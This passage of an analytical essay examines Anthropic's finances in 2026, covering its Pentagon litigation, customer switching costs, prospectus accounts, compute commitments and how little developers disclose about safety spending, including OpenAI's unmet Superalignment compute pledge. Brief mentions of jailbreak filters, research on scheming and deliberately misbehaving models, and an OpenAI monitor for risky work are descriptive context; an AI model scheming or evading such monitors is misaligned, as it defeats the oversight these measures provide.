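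The litigation is split between two courts because Hegseth used two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it could challenge one designation in a California district court but had to challenge the other, made under a 2018 procurement law, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts have reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
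|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Temporarily blocks the first designation | |
| April | | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| August | Rules that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic | |
| September 25 | | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The judge in California found the supply chain risk designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026). But the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Morse argued on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

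Anthropic's executives described the damage in court declarations in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs sales to the public sector, expected to lose more than $150 million a year in Pentagon business at once. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, listed private customers:

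- A partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, which ended hopes of more than $100 million in sales.
- Talks with financial institutions over contracts worth about $180 million ran into trouble.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

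Anthropic was asking a court to block the designation, so it had a strong incentive to describe the harm as large. The items Smith priced come to about $300 million, and Ramasamy's figure brings the total to about $450 million, which includes both signed contracts and sales the company only hoped to make. That total is roughly 1 percent of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reached in late May. Rolfes puts the February figure at $14 billion, so revenue more than tripled during the months when the harm should have been greatest. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but even if Anthropic lost the billions Rao cited, the increase in revenue was much larger.

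The company still treats the dispute as a commercial threat. In its prospectus, it warns that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Customers may also delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the losses are.

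Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in America on February 28, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 percent that day, and 9to5Mac cites a 295 percent rise in people deleting the app. Many of these people were reacting to the kind of safety that benefits others, since few ChatGPT users expect to be threatened by an autonomous weapon themselves.

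But they gave up almost nothing by acting on that feeling. A free user who moves to Claude costs Anthropic money to serve and brings in no revenue. To replace $450 million a year, Anthropic would need almost 1.9 million new subscribers at $20 a month, not counting the cost of serving them. An Anthropic spokesperson did say in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* that paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. But the spokesperson also said Claude had been among the top ten apps nearly every day since February 8, almost three weeks before the deadline, so the dispute can't explain all of the growth.

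The timing also fits poorly with the idea that businesses rewarded Anthropic. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, presumably nearly all of it before the dispute peaked in the last days of the month. The share rose by more than 6 points in March, and some of that could have been a reward. But going by Ramp's monthly figures, OpenAI's share also rose in March, from about 34.4 to 35.2 percent, so businesses don't seem to have left OpenAI over its agreement. By September OpenAI had won back much of the spending with cheaper models, although neither company's reputation had obviously changed.

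Anthropic's firmness counted against it with at least one buyer, the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized. A supplier willing to give up a contract over how a customer uses its product may be safer for the world but less dependable for that customer. Few private companies want autonomous weapons, but any of them might wonder what other uses the developer will object to.

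Anthropic's refusal is evidence for premise 5, that commercial success has not weakened the company's priorities. Despite an explicit threat, it gave up sales that it could have estimated in advance and that a rival was ready to take. It could afford to because the Pentagon was a small customer relative to Anthropic's growth. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have made the same choice if the contract had been a quarter of its revenue.

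### When it pays a customer to move

A customer that is no longer enthusiastic about a supplier may stay because switching costs money. Programmers have to adapt prompts written for the old model, test the new one on the company's work and retrain staff, and lawyers and security teams have to approve the new supplier. These switching costs let a developer charge more than its rivals, up to a limit.

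A fixed cost of switching suppliers does least to keep the heaviest users from leaving. Suppose a buyer uses one billion output tokens a month, would have to spend $100,000 to switch, and looks 12 months ahead. It will buy 12,000 million tokens over the year, so it saves money by staying as long as its supplier charges less than $100,000 ÷ 12,000, or about $8.33, more per million output tokens than the rival does. A buyer with the same switching cost but ten times the use would tolerate a premium of only about 83 cents per million.

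At list price, a million output tokens cost $20 from Opus 5.5 and $10 from GPT-6.1 Sol. If both models did a buyer's work equally well with the same number of tokens, the $10 gap would be enough to make the billion-token buyer switch, but not a buyer using half as many tokens. At AT&T's volume of about 45 billion tokens a day, even a $10 million switching cost would justify a premium of only about 62 cents per million tokens.

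The cost of moving to another developer may grow with use, though. A company with fifty AI applications has more to rewrite and test than a company with five. The table compares a single $100,000 cost with a cost of $20,000 for each application that uses 200 million output tokens a month.

| Output tokens a month | Tolerated premium per million, moving costs $100,000 in all | Tolerated premium per million, moving costs $20,000 per application |
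|---|---|---|
| 200 million | $41.67 | $8.33 |
| 1 billion | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| 10 billion | $0.83 | $8.33 |

A heavy user with many small applications finds it as hard to switch providers as a light user does, but one that sends most of its tokens through a single application, such as a coding tool, can switch almost freely.

The time horizon matters as much as the volume. If the billion-token buyer expects the ranking of models to change again in three months, it will tolerate a premium of $33.33, because it would have only three months to recover the cost of moving. Frequent new models could then keep customers where they are. But a company that expects to move often has good reason to pay once for a system that can send the same request to any of several models, after which each move costs little.

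Switching costs also make new customers expensive to win. If a developer can expect to collect up to $100,000 extra from a customer who is locked in, it can afford to offer free use or discounts worth nearly that much to sign the customer up. Rivals will do the same, so much of the profit from lock-in goes to the customer at the start. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) mentions free offers for Codex and the possibility that developers will compete to give away the most.

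### Lock-in and several suppliers at once

Rolfes makes the strongest claim for lock-in. In June he argued that Claude Code, which had 54 percent of corporate spending on AI coding, had become part of customers' compliance rules and their systems for testing and releasing software. Swapping the model, he said, would therefore not dislodge it. He also estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40 percent more each year. That increase shows growing use, but not that customers were unable to leave. Within three months, companies such as Retool and Rippling had moved coding work to OpenAI.

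Some customers stay with a developer out of inertia. In an early 2026 survey of 100 technology chiefs at large companies, the investment firm a16z found that switching costs were rising and that many OpenAI customers still used older models because they "work well enough". This inertia helps a developer keep customers, but it is less useful to a frontier developer that needs them to pay for its newest model.

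Contracts do less to keep customers from leaving Anthropic than they do for most business software companies. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and make no commitment beyond a year, while its own computing contracts run for years. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that large can employ engineers to make switching easy, and they can ask for a discount without switching.

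Ramp's data mostly shows that customers are free to switch. Kharazian reports that in January the monthly cancellation rate among businesses was about 4 percent at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At that rate, about 39 percent would leave within a year. That month, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so they already had an approved alternative. In a poll of 600 technology chiefs for the software company Dataiku, 81 percent expected to rely on at least two model suppliers in 2026. Dataiku sells tools for using several models, which may have influenced the questions.

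The customers who use the most AI also have the most alternatives. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* covers businesses that buy through gateways to many developers' models. In June they made up 5.8 percent of Ramp's AI buyers, but their median spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all AI buyers. Almost all of them (93.2 percent) also paid Anthropic, so they had added alternatives without leaving it.

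The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some evidence of how long a difficult switch between AI suppliers takes. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where security approval is slow. Fortune (2026) reports that about three months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one supplier. The Pentagon had a political interest in claiming quick progress, and it was acting on an order rather than to save money. Still, if its claim is roughly right, a private company with a strong enough reason could probably move most of its work within a few months.

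### Corporate resistance to AI bills

By early summer 2026, many companies had such a reason. Kharazian notes that Uber's technology chief said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. On June 1, hours after Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a share offering, Altman told CNBC that concern about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* collected similar complaints. A consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40 percent of them had cut costs by less than 10 percent with AI.

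Altman had something to gain from the complaint, since OpenAI was about to compete on price, and the half-billion-dollar bill is a secondhand story about an unnamed company. The bills are small for most large companies. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter this came to less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses. The resistance comes mainly from the heavy users, who bring in most of the money.

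Companies have responded by controlling which model their staff use. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Kharazian, Ramp) describes businesses that set a cheaper model as the default for everyone. This can reduce a developer's revenue even if no customer cancels. Opus, Fable and Sol supplied 53 percent of tokens at their August peak and 45 percent a few weeks later. Median spending among the top 1 percent of businesses fell by 9.7 percent in August, to $7,205 per employee. August is a holiday month, and spending had more than recovered by October, so the companies' controls slowed its growth more than they reversed it.

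Developers can also lose pricing power without first losing customers. In June, Kharazian saw no loss of business to open-weight models, and thought this helped explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had not cut prices broadly. But OpenAI began cutting prices at the end of July. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses edged up in August, even as the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens was falling from its March peak of $1.15 towards 68 cents.

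## From price to surplus: what the published accounts show

Until October 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks to judge whether Anthropic's sales covered its costs. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, gave accounts to the end of June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added the third quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited and end on September 30, so they cover only the first days or weeks of the September price cuts.

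### Revenue against computing

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. It reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Computing costs grew much more slowly than revenue until the summer of 2026. Lorica notes that the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

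The table uses Sacra's figures, in billions of dollars. The computing costs for the first two quarters and the first quarter's operating result are calculated from totals for longer periods.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
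| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and computing costs by $2.2 billion, so each extra dollar spent on computing came with about $3.15 of extra revenue. From the second quarter to the third, each extra dollar came with only $1.25. That ended a long run of improvement, though a single quarter can make the business look worse than it is, because much of the extra computing goes into models that Anthropic hasn't sold yet.

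The accounts support premise 2, that sales have to fund frontier models, more than the size of Anthropic's fundraising would suggest. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh. It had therefore spent less than $10 billion of investors' money, while its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion. Revenue is not the same as cash received, but customers seem to have paid for roughly two-thirds of what Anthropic had spent.

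### Why a profit became a loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it blamed two items: $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

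The donation charge was more than three times the loss. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The charge used no cash in the quarter and was unrelated to token prices.

The short-term computing matters more for the future. The $5.0 billion is the whole bill, including the extra that Anthropic paid for buying at short notice. The company did not give a figure for that extra, and said only that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. If the long-term price was just over 11 percent lower, buying in advance would have avoided the loss. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, as that comes into service.

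Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives to staff. That margin was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third, or about $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion. The adjusted figures are generous, because shares are a real cost to existing shareholders and a company competing for AI researchers can't easily stop granting them. But Anthropic's operations also brought in cash, $3.9 billion in the first half and about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, despite the reported loss.

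The second quarter may have been more profitable than normal. Analytics Drift, a technology newsletter, points out that SpaceX's share prospectus lists a reduced rate for Anthropic's computing in May and June, below the full $1.25 billion a month. A discount of about 40 percent over those two months would equal the quarter's entire operating profit. But Anthropic was still moving onto SpaceX's machines at the time, so it may have paid less because it received less computing.

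### Losses on convertible notes

Of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion. If the company's value doubles, the shares are worth $2 billion, and the company must record a $1 billion loss even though it has paid out no cash.

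Most of the loss came from the rise in Anthropic's valuation, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. If the valuation had fallen, the same accounting would have produced a gain. Earlier shareholders bear the loss by ending up with a smaller part of the company, and it takes no money from computing or research. The $1.26 billion operating loss over the same nine months is far more relevant to whether customers can fund frontier models.

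### What the 85 percent margin measures

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, gives an encouraging figure of 85 percent. This matches Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026, which is roughly its inference margin, before training and other costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of the tokens Anthropic served to customers at $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.28 billion, which gives a gross margin of 85.3 percent.

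The same half-year looks very different after the other costs.

| Costs deducted, first half of 2026 | Left over | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, $2.4 billion | $13.9 billion | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure, $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| All running costs, $17.0 billion | −$0.7 billion | −4% |

Out of each dollar of revenue, about 15 cents went on serving customers. About 40 cents went on other computing, presumably mostly training and experiments, and 49 cents on everything else, including staff. Together these come to $1.04. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the half-year, so it probably includes other research costs.)

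The 85 percent figure may also slightly overstate the margin, because Anthropic's revenue includes the fees of the cloud marketplaces that handle nearly half its sales. If the marketplaces kept a fifth of those sales, and Anthropic recorded their fees outside the cost of serving customers, the margin after fees would be about 76 percent. Even then, Anthropic would not have been selling tokens below cost in the first half.

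Rivals can also see from a high margin how far they could cut prices. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with these figures in mind. A rival with the same serving costs as Anthropic could charge 20 cents where Anthropic charges a dollar and still make a small profit on each job, but not nearly enough to pay for training the next model.

### How much more a developer must sell after a price cut

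The gross margin determines how much extra business a developer needs to make up for a price cut. Suppose a job sells for *P* and the gross margin is *m*, so each job costs (1 − *m*)*P* to serve and earns a gross profit of *mP*. If the developer cuts the price by a fraction *d* and the serving cost stays the same, each job earns (*m* − *d*)*P*. To keep the same total gross profit, the developer must multiply the number of jobs by *m*/(*m* − *d*). If *d* is as large as *m*, no number of jobs is enough.

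If the serving cost falls by the same fraction as the price, each job earns (1 − *d*)*mP*. The number of jobs then has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*), whatever the margin.

| Price cut | Margin 85%, same unit cost | Margin 70%, same unit cost | Margin 50%, same unit cost | Unit cost falls as much as price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.31 times | 1.40 times | 1.67 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.89 times | 2.33 times | 5 times | 1.67 times |
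| 60% | 3.4 times | 7 times | Impossible | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 17 times | Impossible | Impossible | 5 times |

A developer with an 85 percent margin can survive one large price cut fairly easily, but the cut lowers its margin, which makes the next one harder. If serving costs don't change, a 40 percent cut reduces that margin to 75 percent. To keep gross profit the same, the number of jobs would have to grow by a factor of 1.89 after the first cut and by a further factor of 2.14 after a second 40 percent cut. Reducing serving costs prevents the margin from shrinking, so research into efficiency matters even to a company whose serving costs are only 15 percent of revenue.

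Anthropic's filing provides one quarter of data for testing the rule. The company said price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so they amounted to an average price cut of about 3.4 percent. At an 85 percent margin, usage had to grow by about 4 percent to offset the cut. Measured at the old prices, usage grew by about 52 percent.

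Price cuts also explain little of the fall in revenue per dollar of computing. With the $600 million added back, the third-quarter figure would have been $1.78 instead of $1.72, still well below the second quarter's $2.08. About five-sixths of the fall came from computing costs growing faster than usage. Lower prices may have contributed indirectly, since customers who pay less per token can afford more tokens, which Anthropic needs more chips to serve.

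The $600 million leaves out two important effects of competition: customers moving to a cheaper Claude model without any list price changing, and sales that Anthropic lost to OpenAI. It also shows very little of the effect of September's changes, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only nine days of the quarter and the cut to the price of Fable's cached input had been in force for a month.

A broader cut would cost far more. According to Sacra, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from metered use, where a price cut affects revenue immediately, and the rest came from subscriptions. A 20 percent cut to all metered prices, with no change in usage, would have reduced third-quarter revenue by about $2.7 billion, slightly more than the quarter's adjusted operating profit.

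### Computing that Anthropic has already agreed to buy

Anthropic's largest financial risk is its commitments to buy or lease computing and infrastructure, which lie outside its past results. The November 2 amendment put these commitments at about $895.4 billion. A November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier estimates based on the October filing ranged from the $441 billion in the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, to Parekh's $800 billion.

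| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

The bill is therefore largest in the late 2020s. In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs ran at about $39 billion a year. If it spent $117 billion a year and still earned $1.72 in revenue per dollar of computing, as it did that quarter, it would need about $202 billion in annual revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

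Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Revenue would have to grow by about 44 percent a year to reach $202 billion by spring 2029, roughly the middle of the expensive period. It grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. But if prices fell by 40 percent a year, usage would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year to reach the same revenue.

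Anthropic could be released from only part of this bill. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). 吕 explains that these apply before the arrangements take effect, and that the conditions include partners obtaining financing, finishing facilities and getting regulatory approval, so they are not simply a right for Anthropic to change its mind. A partner that fails to raise money would reduce Anthropic's bill, but could also leave it without enough computing capacity to meet customer demand.

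The SpaceX contract is easier to leave. It runs until May 2029 and could cost up to $45 billion, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic can therefore leave if demand falls, but SpaceX, whose AI business competes with Anthropic, can also end the contract if demand rises.

The contracts with the large cloud companies are much firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes three of them at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110.0 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays as the companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays payment.

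Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, about a fifth of its computing bill for the following 12 months. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending by offering discounts. These contracts make revenue more predictable.

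Fixed commitments make a price war more dangerous because a developer can't cut those costs when its sales fall. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million, spend $50 million on computing to serve customers and spend $40 million on everything else, so each makes a $10 million profit. A price war forces both to cut prices by 20 percent, and each still loses a fifth of its customers. Revenue falls to $64 million. A developer that rents chips by the month can give up a fifth of them and loses $16 million. One that has signed for years of capacity still pays for all of it and loses $26 million.

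The commitments also change how much a developer gains from efficiency. If a new model needs 40 percent less computing per job, a developer with monthly contracts can rent fewer chips. A developer with fixed contracts pays the same bill and gains only if it can use the spare chips, for example to serve more customers or train the next model. After a 40 percent price cut, a developer with a completely fixed computing bill has to sell 1.67 times as many jobs to earn the same profit, compared with five times as many for a developer that pays for computing by the job and had a 50 percent margin before the cut. But the developer with the fixed bill loses more if the extra customers don't come.

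Buying too little is expensive too, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. A developer that expects its sales to triple has good reason to sign long contracts, because otherwise it would have to pay more at short notice or turn customers away. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to decline.

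### The share offering

Investors' money gives Anthropic a lot of time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed to offer 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. By the time the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 1,127 million shares at $83, including 147 million under the underwriters' option to buy extra shares. Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Just over two weeks earlier, 吕 had reported that some investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

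Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The offering and the accompanying private sale added about $118 billion before fees. The total of roughly $250 billion is about three and a half times the computing bill for the 12 months to September 2027 and more than half of everything due before 2031.

This weakens the claim that a safety-focused developer must fund frontier models from sales. Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's spending so far, but its spending over the next few years depends on both customers and investors. Investors paid $83 a share because they expected sales to keep growing, so a price war that damaged those expectations would make it harder to raise money again, even if Anthropic still had plenty of cash.

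### Rivals that can lose money for longer

Google can draw on Alphabet's advertising profits and also has a cost advantage. Sacra notes that Google trains and runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres, which can make inference cheaper. Anthropic pays Google for computing and is also leasing about $161 billion of Google chip systems through Broadcom. What Anthropic pays presumably includes a profit for these suppliers, so Google could sell a job at a price that covers its own costs but not Anthropic's.

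Google has reasons not to put too much price pressure on Anthropic, though. It owns Anthropic shares, and Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion. If a price war left Anthropic unable to pay, Google would lose one of its largest computing customers.

Like Google, Meta can fund its models from advertising, and it has less reason to avoid price cuts. A 20 percent cut in metered prices would wipe out Anthropic's adjusted profit, but Meta earns nothing directly from its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, so it has no such profit to lose. Google and Meta both still have to justify their AI spending to shareholders, which limits how long they can subsidize their models.

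No large advertising company funds OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover its losses. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

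OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, compared with $1.04 at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. But these figures cover different periods. Anthropic spent about $2.80 for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's figures may also have improved since 2025.

Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest annualized revenue figure had passed OpenAI's by August. But Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) points out that Anthropic books cloud marketplace sales in full, so its figure includes the marketplaces' fees. If those fees were a fifth of marketplace sales, Anthropic's $65 billion would have been about $59 billion without them.

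The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 would cover almost six years of losses at its 2025 rate. It went back to investors that autumn, which suggests it plans to spend much faster than in 2025. It then had to lower its fundraising target, so investors' willingness to subsidize cheap tokens has limits. OpenAI can probably keep its prices low through 2027, but unlike Google, it can't do so indefinitely.

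### Whether growth is outrunning the price cuts

Up to September, Anthropic's growth easily made up for its own price cuts, but it didn't quite keep pace with the company's costs, mainly because of short-term computing and the donation charge. Adjusted margins fell modestly, by four percentage points in a quarter, mostly because of computing costs, according to the accounts. The accounts can't show the effect of September's price cuts.

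Annualized revenue grew by about 18 percent a month between late May and the end of July, then by about 7 percent a month through the end of October. The price cuts, stronger competition from OpenAI and the difficulty of growing quickly from a larger base may each explain some of the slowdown.

A rough calculation shows how much growth Anthropic needs now. Its costs other than computing and donation matching were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year. Adding the $70.7 billion of computing due by September 2027 gives about $93 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 3 percent a month from October's annual rate of $80 billion to cover that over the year. Anthropic will surely hire more people and buy more computing, so it will need faster growth than that, but 7 percent a month would leave a comfortable surplus.

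If prices instead fell by another 20 percent and usage stopped growing, revenue would be about $64 billion and the operating loss about $29 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) judges that the prospectus describes a real business but leaves open whether it can grow fast enough to pay for its computing. With $250 billion in hand, Anthropic could cover a loss of about $29 billion for several years, but it would feel pressure to cut spending long before it ran out of money. Because its computing contracts are mostly fixed, staff and research would be the easiest costs to cut.

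## Whether surplus becomes safety research, and whether money is the limit

If Anthropic had to cut research and staff, outsiders could not tell how much of the cut fell on safety. No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on safety research, and the figure would be hard to calculate even with full access to the accounts.

### What to count

Outside experts grade AI companies twice a year in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its survey separates "immediate product safety" from forward-looking research. Product safety includes preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Forward-looking research includes interpretability and the study of models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

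Customers want much of the product work and also benefit from some of the research. A Fortune feature on Amodei discusses Anthropic's alignment and interpretability research under the heading "Safety leads to sales". The best-known example of research that benefits customers is training models on human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

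Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on work it labels safety. Of this, $200 million pays for filters and reliability tests that customers demand, $200 million pays for research that both lowers the risk of catastrophe and improves the product, and $100 million pays for research with no commercial use. If a purely commercial rival would have paid for all the filters and tests and half of the research that improves the product, the safety mission adds $200 million of safety work. A stricter critic might count only the $100 million for research with no commercial use.

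The $200 million matters most to the argument that sales fund safety, because competition alone would produce the rest. It is also the part most vulnerable to cuts in a price war, because customers may leave a developer that drops its filters but won't notice for years if it drops a study of deception in small models.

Some safety costs never appear as research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that watches OpenAI's riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A company could classify this added cost as safety spending, security spending or the cost of running agents.

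### What the developers disclose

The Index's 2026 survey asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. OpenAI instead listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and work against scheming. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability and safeguards groups, and a red-team group that looks for dangerous abilities in its models.

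Anthropic's share-offering documents don't appear to give a safety figure either, since its accounts combine safety research with the research that makes models more capable. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that these disclosures describe effort rather than results. Spending would be a simple measure of effort, so its absence is a little surprising. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. If so, the missing figure could be larger than investors would like.

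Outsiders can't work out the figure from computing use, because developers now disclose less about that too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with computing among the major gaps in disclosure.

The Index's grades are an imperfect substitute for spending figures. The experts judged policies, tests and published research, so the grades measure practice and favour companies that publish a lot. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The grades suggest that wealth explains little. Meta has far larger profits than Anthropic to draw on but scored only 1.32, and Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest companies, scored 0.87, against 0.88 for the much smaller Z.ai.

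Another option is to count research papers. The Index took its evidence on research from AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked companies' safety publications until September 2025, and added later papers itself. A count misses unpublished work and gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. It also can't show what a company would have published without a safety mission.

### OpenAI's promise of computing

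In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with it.

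The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company has 100 units of computing in the first year and triples its capacity every year, it has 4,000 units in total over four years. Safety research would get 80 units, or 2 percent of the total, if the company set aside 20 of the original units every year, but only half a percent if it set aside 20 units once and used them up over the four years.

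It was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the final year. The team instead got its computing power from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned Superalignment's requests down. The team published a study of a weaker model controlling a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

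The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If OpenAI had delivered the computing at an even 5 percent a year, the team would have received about 4 percent in its ten months. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the same pool of computing, the team got a quarter to a half of that amount. But if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year, the team was roughly on schedule, which shows how little the promise committed the company to.

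Kahn's sources were anonymous and knew the team's side best, but Leike publicly supported their account. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had left days earlier. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Another of the eight, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later worked on Chen and colleagues' study of automated safety researchers.

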